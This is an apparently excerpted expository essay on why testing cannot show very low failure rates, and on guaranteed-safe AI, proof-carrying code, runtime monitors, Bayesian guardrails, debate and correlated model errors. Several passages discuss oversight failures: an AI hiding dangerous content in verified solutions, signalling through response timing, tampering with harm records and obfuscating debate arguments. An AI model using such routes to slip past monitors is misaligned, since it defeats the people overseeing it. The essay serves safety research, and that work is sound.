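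The rule of three treats every trial as separate, but in ordinary engineering a theory can connect trials, so that each test shows more. A beam that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 10, so one heavy test covers every lighter load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can therefore add a safety margin by designing for more stress than they expect. This works when small changes have small effects and engineers can identify a stress to increase. Software usually meets neither condition, because it tends to fail on unusual combinations of events. Driving on a street full of pedestrians and other drivers presents the same difficulty, since no single quantity measures how hard the situation is.

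Engineers can also calculate very low failure rates for some hardware by combining the rates of its parts. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults in separate computers are independent if each computer has its own housing and power supply and is well shielded. This separation doesn't make design errors independent. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is feasible only if few components interact and their failures affect each other in simple ways. Designers can often meet these conditions inside a machine but have much less control over its surroundings.

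Some complex products have earned trust through use. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year. Many copies were in service, so evidence built up quickly, but only after people had started to depend on them. That record ended with a large outage on January 15, 1990.

Gradual improvement is another source of trust, because much of the old evidence still applies when each new design differs only slightly from one with a long record. But even in a mechanical structure, reinforcing one part can shift the strain to another that was not built for it. An AI system that can act in many new ways at once loses most of this advantage.

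Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the limit on how much reliability can be demonstrated depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. A nuclear protection system might need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control involves a huge network of interacting programs. People could therefore have far more confidence in a world model for a sealed machine with a few moving parts than in one for a city.

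One way to cope with the limits of testing is to require less of any single component. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection as well. By 2011, however, some requirements had become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini reported that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier. They saw no matching progress in the ability to show that a system meets such a target.

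## The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The paper begins with the weakness of testing, pointing out that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A million miles of safe test driving is also weak support for a low failure rate if conditions later change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to be required to provide a quantitative safety guarantee above some level of risk.

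### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In the guaranteed-safe AI framework, an AI system's output must pass a check before it affects the world. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that gets closer to such a bound with more computation.

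The definition of guaranteed-safe AI also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. A system whose model omits a relevant effect therefore does not meet the definition, even if its proof is flawless.

For each component, the paper ranks possible approaches by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are the levels for world models, with a column added for what people would have to rely on:

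| Level | World model | What people would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data | Whatever the data happened to contain |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Tests of its predictions |
| 2 | A learned generator of models of cause and effect | Tests of whether it gives enough weight to models that people wrote |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited in full | The experts |
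| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The laws, and a correct description of the system in their terms |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | No assumption about the world |

Level 5 works for some statements about software. Lean-zip's theorem that decompression undoes compression holds for all data, whatever happens outside the computer. A rule against harming people cannot take this form, because the same output can be harmless in one world and deadly in another.

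At level 4, a kernel could check part of the model. A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows every behaviour the detailed one allows. Suppose a detailed model says that a car's brakes slow it by 8 to 9 metres per second every second, and a simpler one says 4 to 10. If the car always stops within 50 metres under the simpler model, it also does under the detailed one. Both models are formal, so a kernel can check that the simpler one is a sound abstraction of the other. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a chain of such steps down to basic physics, which they consider fully accurate for the conditions in which today's AI systems operate. They expect the computation to be immense. Even if it were feasible, somebody would have to specify which arrangement of matter in the physical model represents this car on this road.

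The levels for specifications are:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges how safe the system is |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which an AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | Formulas that an AI system assembles from parts that people have audited |
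| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |

No program checks the specification against what people want at any of these levels. Level 7 describes a perfect specification, but the paper does not explain how anyone could tell they had one.

On the 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, the lower levels are kinds of testing, level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that level 9 is enough if there is a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, and people need to understand only that code. They make no such claim about world models or specifications.

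### What the framework offers for checking the other two

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a world model be readable by people and record where it applies and how uncertain it is. Engineers can write such a model by hand if they know or control the environment, as with aircraft controllers. That may be impossible for a system that deals with the economy or an ecosystem, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program. They expect the main difficulty to be making its predictions accurate, and concede that it may be impossible to make a model of human behaviour both readable and accurate.

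Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI reply to the worry that the world is too complex by arguing that a guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that is safe for *n* steps according to the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and *n* is 10,000, that is about 99%. This is nearly the same as the Hε bound, and someone still has to determine ε.

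Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also argue that an AI system would need accurate predictions to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI can become dangerous in this way, accurate world models must be possible. But a dangerous system needs to be right only about the plan it chooses, while a guarantee needs a model that covers everything that might happen and that people can audit.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that specifications are hard to write. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop tracking it once an AI system optimises for it. Learning the specification from human behaviour does not solve the problem either, because different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, even with unlimited data.

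Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI suggest stating safety for a whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means for a camera system to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can define a collision. AI systems could also propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidate specifications conflict. Regulators and the public could read the written specification and object to its assumptions. These measures would help people judge a specification, but the final judgement would still be theirs.

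### Gatekeepers and readable code

Tegmark and Omohundro published a related plan in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would start with simple hardware, such as sensors and memory devices, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then build larger systems from these parts. Early products might include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a set area or for a set time.

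Omohundro explained how untrusted AI fits into the approach in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by Nora Ammann, another of the framework's 17 authors. He doubts that anyone can prove much directly about the large networks behind language models, and proposes a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world. The network can run any computation, but it has to produce a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little compute, and blocks the solution if the check fails.

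He also blames the 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis for setting computer science back by decades. His argument about proofs is strong, but his own example includes the kind of informal step from requirement to formula that the three thought unavoidable. In it, a DNA synthesiser would make only sequences on a "whitelist", which a biosafety board might draw up. A proof could show that the machine never departs from the list, but the board would still have to decide which sequences are safe.

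Tegmark and Omohundro also want to replace neural networks in finished systems with ordinary software that people can verify. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, AI could write this software directly, or researchers could use tools that extract the algorithm a network has learned and turn it into code. The code would not have to match the network faithfully, because any proof would be about the code and the network would no longer be used.

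Extracting readable code from a neural network works only if the network has learned something that such code can express. This may not always be true, since Vafa and colleagues could not recover Newton's law from the answers of their planet-predicting network. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. It may therefore be easier to write a readable model of a domain than to extract readable code for acting in it.

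### Dickson's objections to world models

In his essay "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", Andrew Dickson argues that researchers have badly underestimated these problems. Ammann quotes and answers his objections. She argues that guaranteed-safe AI deserves serious investment, but does not claim it will succeed.

Dickson's main objection is that any proof will be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann agrees, but replies that a simplified model can still be true. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 49. In her terms, a guarantee needs a model that is sound (all its claims are true), but the model need not be complete (include everything that is true).

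This shows that a guarantee does not need a perfect model of the world. But the soundness of any particular model is still an assumption, as it was for the car's brakes.

In one of Ammann's examples, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulator, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot went on to beat most human players. Ammann notes that this approximation has no certified error bound. The robot could do without one because a bad prediction would lose it only a point.

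Dickson also argues that a proof would need detailed and complete measurements of the starting conditions. Ammann replies convincingly that a bound needs only a range for those conditions, unlike an exact prediction, which needs exact measurements. In the braking example, a proof that covers every speed up to 20 metres per second requires people to trust only that the car's speed is within that range, which a speedometer can check.

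His next objection concerns physical systems. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but this did not guarantee that it would land safely or that its computer would not short-circuit. Ammann accepts that existing verified systems are simpler than the ones she has in mind and require a lot of work. She predicts that AI assistants will soon help experts write formal models of much more complicated systems, but says people can reasonably disagree.

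### Weaker guarantees and shorter ones

Dickson accuses advocates of promising failure rates of zero. Ammann replies that a guarantee can also be a bound, such as a chance of at most 1% that a component will overheat. She wants models that can express two kinds of uncertainty. A model might give a 3% chance of a skid, or only a range, such as 1% to 5%, in which case the proof has to hold for every value in that range.

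This works for doubts that somebody has thought of and put into the model. The true chance may still be outside the range, or the model may leave out a hazard. Suppose engineers prove a bound of 1% and are 99.9% sure that the model is sound. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, the total chance of failure is at most about 1.1%, so doubt about the model adds little. If the proven bound is one in a billion instead, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

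Dickson expects any guarantees to last only a short time. Ammann thinks short guarantees can be enough, and describes a design with two controllers. An advanced controller, possibly an AI, operates the system while a simple, cautious one stands by. At each step, a checker has to show only that the next couple of steps will leave the system in a state from which the cautious controller can make it safe. If it cannot, the cautious controller takes over. This largely meets the objection about time, and fewer steps also leave less room for errors to build up. But the world model determines which states count as recoverable. If it assumes a dry road, it may class a car on ice as recoverable after the car can no longer stop.

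A clever AI system could also hide something dangerous in a solution that passes the check. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, and this choice conveys at most one bit of information.

A commenter asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person, but noted that nobody knows a safe value for N and that an AI system might also send signals through how long it takes to answer. The proposal replaces a vague fear with a specific limit, but that limit is an unproven assumption about people.

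### Defining harm, and matching a proof to a machine

Critics also doubt that a formal specification can capture what people mean by safety. Ammann replies that a safety specification needs only to identify the states a particular system must never enter, and that a separate specification can cover how well the system should perform. She admits that this does not close the gap between specification and intent, but says that other approaches to AI safety have the same gap and make it harder to see.

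Ammann is right that avoiding a few bad states is easier to specify than doing what people want. Her proposal for DNA synthesis shows that this can greatly simplify a problem, but it also leaves something out. Dickson considers provably safe DNA synthesis machines unrealistic. In Ammann's account of his essay, he thinks that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann instead proposes comparing every protein that the virus's genes code for with every protein on the surface of human cells. Each comparison would model only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can help the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect a person.

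The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, which are designed to enter cells, so Ammann adds a second stage in which researchers develop antibodies against each flagged fragment. She says all this is beyond current capabilities. The rule would cover only viruses that infect humans, so a virus that destroys wheat would pass, and a gene for a toxin might too, unless somebody thought to add rules for them. Her method makes the calculation much smaller by relying on a person's judgement of which harms to include.

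Dickson's last objection is that even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show a buyer that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Its circuits may differ, or someone may have added a backdoor. Ammann suggests using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie each proof to a particular system. This could show that nobody has swapped the proof or the software, but not that a factory built the chip according to the design, so the hardware remains in the trusted base. By May 2026, Ammann was listing how to check that a machine matches its proof as an open challenge.

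### Where the approach applies

Ammann limits the approach to areas that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots because she considers specifying safety for natural language intractable. She also excludes AI systems that can discover new physical principles, because these systems might act in ways the world model does not cover.

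These limits make Ammann's claims easier to defend, but they also give critics a new argument. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk "Formal Verification is Overrated" she was also answering, apparently wrote a comment complaining that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when discussing feasibility, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when discussing importance. The commenter called the plans "vaporware" and wrote that monitoring a system for anomalies would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

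The last remark is a fair criticism of the name but not of the proposal, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor checks for signs that the conditions have failed. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed-safe AI, sees it as one layer of protection among several and therefore considers "guaranteed" a misnomer.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest effort to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple started it, and it has run since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in physical settings with mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

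The programme has since changed substantially. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the plan to fund a team developing specialised AI for writing models and proofs because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its software tools. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in the physical world. It has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director.

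In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by making verified software much cheaper. Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because engineers know exactly how a program is supposed to run. Earlier work there had also succeeded in an American military research programme, where verified software that included seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

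Even in cybersecurity, a proof needs a world model that describes what attackers can do. Omohundro points out that proofs about software are enough only if an attacker is limited to the intended digital channels. If the attacker can physically access the machine, the proof also needs a model of the device.

ARIA's reasons for the change partly support both sides. Ammann was right to expect rapid progress in AI-written proofs. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but argued that modelling and specification were the hardest parts. The 2026 thesis identifies much the same remaining problem. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit carefully.

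One part of the programme aims to build tools for this human work. The tools would help people express what they want, write models and specifications with AI, and find hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the funding call, mentions AI assistants that help people review world models, and samples of predicted events that people can check for plausibility. The call offered a combined £14.2 million for this work and the underlying software infrastructure. In *Safeguarded AI*, Vilkinsons (2026), chief executive of the software company HASH, writes that the company leads the research on how people and AI should work together.

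According to ARIA, HASH's team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry while building its supply chain models. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out what a model should include, but a team modeling an electrical grid would have to do much of that work again.

In the thesis, Ammann also proposes ways for the people a system affects to deliberate about which risks are acceptable. Ammann suggests that verification might have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in subjects such as climate and epidemics, where scientists are unsure what causes what. Smith recommended the same change of wording in 1985.

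Other research agendas also treat this as a separate subject. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, puts "Specification & Validation: Defining the system's purpose" and design under separate headings.

The ARIA thesis says a small team should be able to "reliably steer, audit, and trust" a much larger group of AI agents, but it gives no target for how many errors the reviewers should catch. Ammann does not want AI to write the models alone, in case it introduces mistakes or deliberate deceptions, and she wants people to be able to audit every model in full. If there is too much to read, the reviewers will depend on AI tools to choose what to show them, and these tools can fail to mention a missing hazard as well as point one out.

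## Small checks that cover part of the gap

Nobody has a small program that checks a whole world model or specification, but researchers have built five kinds of small check that cover parts of them. Each kind leaves something different for people to trust.

### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code is a way to run a program from a source that nobody trusts. The sender supplies the program along with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient's computer checks the proof first. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, tried to make the part that the recipient must trust as small as possible. Their version, for the Sparc processor, comes to 2,668 lines:

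| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| The proof checker, written in C | 803 |
| Axioms and definitions for logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| How numbers encode the processor's instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| The definition of safety | 105 |

The theorem is that the program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a permitted range. To state it, Appel and colleagues had to describe the processor. Their model represents the machine's state as two lists of numbers, one for the registers (the processor's small internal stores) and one for the memory. It relates the state before each instruction to the state after it. For example, an instruction might add registers 2 and 3, put the sum in register 1 and leave everything else the same.

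The model has no next state if the next instruction is illegal or would load from a forbidden address. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. Suppose the recipient permits addresses 1,000 to 1,999, and a program loads from whatever address is in register 2. Register 2 could start at 5,000, so no proof of safety exists. If the program first checks that the address is in range, and skips the load when it isn't, the sender can prove the program safe. As with Lean's comparator, the recipient fixes the theorem, so the sender cannot substitute an easier one.

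Earlier systems required more trust. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, count about 26,000 trusted lines in one by George Necula, most of them in a component that reads the program and works out what the sender has to prove. Such systems also take their rules for reasoning about programs as axioms, and other researchers found an unsound rule in SpecialJ, a system for Java. In the design by Appel and colleagues, the sender has to prove these rules from the model of the processor. Proofs in their prototype were up to about 1,000 times the size of the program. Wu and colleagues designed a version with much smaller proofs that needs only 366 more trusted lines.

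The 803-line checker easily meets Barendregt's standard that a person can verify it by hand. It uses no library code, because an attacker could exploit a bug there. It compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a person to compare with the source to rule out a faulty or malicious compiler. The specification, which makes up the other 70% of the trusted lines, is harder to be sure of. Appel and colleagues could run their proofs through a second, separately written checker, but they had no second specification. They suggest testing the specification by turning its processor model into a simulator and comparing the simulator with a real chip.

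More than half of the trusted lines make up a world model, which covers only part of the instruction set of one type of processor. The definition of safety is short because it uses only terms that the model already defines.

Memory safety suits this method for reasons that do not carry over to harm in general. A program can act only by executing instructions, and the checker treats any instruction missing from the model as illegal, so an omission inconveniences the sender but does not endanger the recipient. A road model has no such default, because rain affects the car even if the model omits it. Memory safety is also a condition on single steps, and the same 105 lines apply to every program. Harm depends on what happens outside the machine. A memory-safe program can calculate the wrong dose for a patient, and a definition of safety that ruled this out would have to include some medical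 knowledge.

In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading permitted addresses on some memory chips can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. The model that Appel and colleagues wrote leaves out this effect because it assumes that reading an address never changes the memory, so a checker would accept a program that flips bits this way.

### Checking each step while a system runs

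KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for machines that combine software with physical motion, and engineers have used it to verify an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its kernel has under 2,000 lines. Platzer (2019) points out in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that renaming the file of its bouncing-ball proof to "car" does not make any actual car safer.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a method for checking whether a particular machine, on a particular run, has so far done only what its model allows. The method is not meant to show that the model is right in general.

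The running example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the water level *x*, picks a flow *f* into or out of the tank, and measures again within ε seconds. In the model, the level changes by *f* every second. The controller may pick a flow of at most (*m* − *x*)/ε, where *m* is the maximum level, so the tank cannot overflow before the next measurement. With *m* = 100 litres, *x* = 98 and ε = 10 seconds, the highest permitted flow is 0.2 litres per second.

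ModelPlex produces three monitors for this tank:

- The controller monitor checks a decision before it takes effect. If the control software picks a flow of 0.5, the monitor discards it and substitutes a flow that the proof covers.
- The model monitor checks each pair of successive readings. After 10 seconds at 0.2, the level should be 100. If the sensor reads 99, the tank may be leaking, and in any case the proof no longer applies to it.
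- The prediction monitor allows for a limited error in the model. If the real flow may exceed the chosen one by up to 0.05, a choice of 0.2 could bring the level to 100.5, so the highest permitted choice falls to 0.15.

Monitoring the safety condition directly would be simpler, but the alarm would sound only after the tank had overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a safe state and every pair of readings passes the model monitor, then the latest state is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes this as one state inheriting the safety proof from the state before.

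The proof assistant derives the monitor's formula from the model and proves it correct. Evaluating the formula takes a few additions and comparisons per reading. The control software can be a neural network, since the monitor checks only its decisions. Some of the tools must still be trusted, because KeYmaera X normally relies on outside programs to settle questions of arithmetic.

A runtime monitor is a small, mechanical check of a world model against the world, so it can expose a bad model. Platzer notes that a real bouncing ball fails the monitor for his textbook example because the example assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces.

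The check detects a violation only after it has happened, though, as the earlier example of the car on a wet road shows. The model assumes a deceleration of at least 8 metres per second squared, so if the monitor takes ten readings a second, full braking should cut the speed by at least 0.8 metres per second between readings. On the wet road the speed drops by only 0.4, and the monitor raises an alarm after a tenth of a second. By then the car is 28 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 19.6 metres per second, and needs 48 metres to stop. The fallback in this model is full braking, which the car is already doing, so it hits the obstacle as hard as it would have without a monitor.

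To prevent the crash, engineers need a fallback proved safe under weaker assumptions, and the system must switch to it in time. They could design a prediction monitor on the assumption that the car decelerates at only 4 metres per second squared. To stop within 30 metres, the car must then go no faster than the square root of 2 × 4 × 30, or about 15.5 metres per second, and the monitor would enforce this limit before any obstacle appeared. On ice, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car would hit the obstacle at about 11 metres per second even if it kept to this limit.

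Mitsch and Platzer accept that no guarantee is possible if the real system can differ from the model without bound. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to uncertain sensors. After an alarm, the extended method guarantees only that, according to the model, the fallback could have recovered the system if it had stepped in when the deviation began.

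A monitor can detect a wrong assumption only when the system tests that assumption. Drivers seldom brake hard, and gentle braking on a wet road looks much like gentle braking on a dry one, so a car could make many trips in the rain without producing a reading that contradicts its model. The monitor also checks only the quantities in the model, so it won't warn about the driver behind or an obstacle that the sensor has missed.

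### Taking the most cautious of many theories

A runtime monitor works with one model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that uses many models, called theories. Each theory has a starting probability, called its prior, which the Bayesian method described earlier updates as evidence arrives. Before an AI system acts, the guardrail calculates the chance of harm under each theory that is still plausible and blocks the action if the highest figure is above a limit.

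They explain this with a committee in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee votes, the others may outvote the correct member. If it always adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, that estimate will be at least as high as the correct one.

The guardrail needs a rule for deciding which theories are still plausible. It lists them from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those above it. A guardrail for a car might have three theories about the road:

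| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm at the current speed |
|---|---|---|
| The road is dry | 90% | 0.1% |
| The road is wet | 9% | 20% |
| The road is icy | 1% | 60% |

If α is 5%, the guardrail drops the icy theory, whose probability is less than 5% of the total, and keeps the dry and wet theories. Its bound on the chance of harm is then 20%. If α is 0.5%, it keeps all three theories and the bound is 60%. The average chance of harm across the three theories, weighted by their probabilities, would be about 2.5%.

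Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory, and so the guardrail's estimate of harm is never too low. The proof relies on the data being generated by the true theory. Such data can be misleading for a while, but the chance that they ever push the true theory's posterior probability below a hundredth of its prior is at most 1%.

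The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list, with a prior above zero. If there is oil on the road and no theory includes oil, the bound can be too low. The probabilities add up to 100% even when the true theory is missing, so a poor theory can look almost certain if the others are worse. A separate test, such as a runtime monitor, would have to detect that none of the theories fits.

Even if the true theory is on the list, someone has to choose α. If the true theory's prior was one in a million and people want to be 99% sure of keeping it, α has to be below one in a hundred million. Nobody can calculate the right value without knowing which theory is true. A very small α also lets in far-fetched theories, and for almost any action, at least one of them is likely to predict harm.

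Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulated game with up to 25 rounds. In each round, the player pulls one of ten levers and gets a reward that depends on a hidden rule. If the reward is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends. The player starts with 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely, and the true one is always among them. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below about one in 20,000.

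Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to zero prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the player earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimated risk was usually below 50%. At middling values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that simply averaged over the theories. This was a small game with a complete list of theories, so a realistic setting would probably be much harder.

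The method also needs data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how to produce them to future work. They do discuss one difficulty, which is that the theories "harm has occurred" and "somebody has recorded harm" make the same predictions as long as the records are right, so data cannot separate them. With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both theories. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper. This again requires the right theory to be on the list.

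The formula for the bound is short, but evaluating it means searching all the plausible theories, and a realistic world model would have far too many to list. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate the probabilities. They ask how to ensure that the AI system proposing the actions has not learned to find loopholes in those estimates. Such a network would be a large, opaque part of the trusted base.

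### Settling a large claim with a few human judgements

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, has shown that checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it, even when no short proof exists. A verifier with little time can question a powerful prover that it does not trust, choosing some questions at random so that the prover cannot prepare for them. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that such a verifier can settle any question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an enormous amount of time.

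In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a related way to check AI systems' claims, in which two systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. Each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge needs to look only at the point where they disagree.

Suppose an AI system, A, reports that 310 of the 1,024 clauses in a contract put a duty on the tenant, and a second system, B, disputes the count. A must then give separate counts for the first and second halves of the contract that add up to 310. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and B picks it. A splits that half in the same way, and after ten rounds the dispute is about a single clause. A judge reads that clause and decides who is right. If A's total is correct and A answers honestly throughout, B has no false count to pick.

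The 2018 debate proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, according to the related-work section of *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed that assumption for several kinds of problem. In their protocols, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. For a legal contract, a person would read the same small number of sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand. They also proved a version for judges whose answers vary at random, and formalised its main theorem in Lean. A kernel can therefore check the theorem, but not whether a real judge matches the kind of judge it describes.

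A dishonest debater may be able to build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose debater A claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A splits the claim into "there is no factor in the lower half of the range" and "there is no factor in the upper half". A quick test shows debater B that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, so B can't tell which half to attack. Here B could offer the test as evidence instead, but many disputes have no such shortcut.

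Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way round this in a 2025 paper, "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate". One AI system breaks the claim into parts, and a second gives a probability for each part, which lets the second express doubt about the whole without locating the flaw. Their guarantee relies on a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in these probabilities do not change the conclusion. Somebody would have to judge whether a real argument meets that assumption. "How to Avoid Debate" instead studies protocols in which a verifier questions a single AI system.

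All these protocols take the human judgements as given. Random mistakes in those judgements are easy to deal with. If a judge is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of five judgements is right about 99% of the time. Consistent mistakes are much more serious. Suppose the judge would always misread ten of the 1,024 clauses as putting a duty on the tenant. If A knows which ones, it can add ten to the total and win every challenge. The judge's 99% average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the debaters choose which clause the judge reads.

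People also have to decide how to break up the question. One clause might let the landlord change the rent due date without notice, and another might charge a fee for late payment. A judge could accept each clause but object to the two together. If people define a fair contract as one in which every clause is fair, the debate will miss this problem.

Debate seems better suited to checking specifications than world models. If a person understands a question about what they want, their answer is close to being the standard the specification has to meet. They have no special authority on how well brakes work on a wet road, so a debate about that can at best lead the judge to a measurement, and the judge then has to trust whoever took it.

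### Comparing separately built models

Two teams can build world models separately, and a very small program can then compare their predictions. As with independent Lean kernels, agreement is weaker evidence if the teams tend to make the same mistakes.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, mentioned earlier, shows how often ordinary programs written from the same specification can fail together. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. On a million further inputs, six versions never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

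Having several versions still helped. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average. The published counts imply that if three randomly chosen versions had voted, at least two would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, so voting made failures about 19 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million, more than 600 times rarer than for a single version.

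People increasingly use language models to write formal models and to check them, so it matters whether language models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

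| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 60% | 42.3% |
| Same wrong answer, if both chose at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Using models from different companies would not help much. In a statistical analysis of the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and sharing a company added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy made more difference, with the figure rising to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So the models people would most want to use as checkers are also the ones whose remaining mistakes overlap most.

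These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would pick the same ones more often than chance would predict. A few questions may also have wrong answer keys, so two models that both answered them correctly would be counted as sharing a mistake. But a tempting mistake that both models make is still a problem for cross-checking, whatever the reason they make it.

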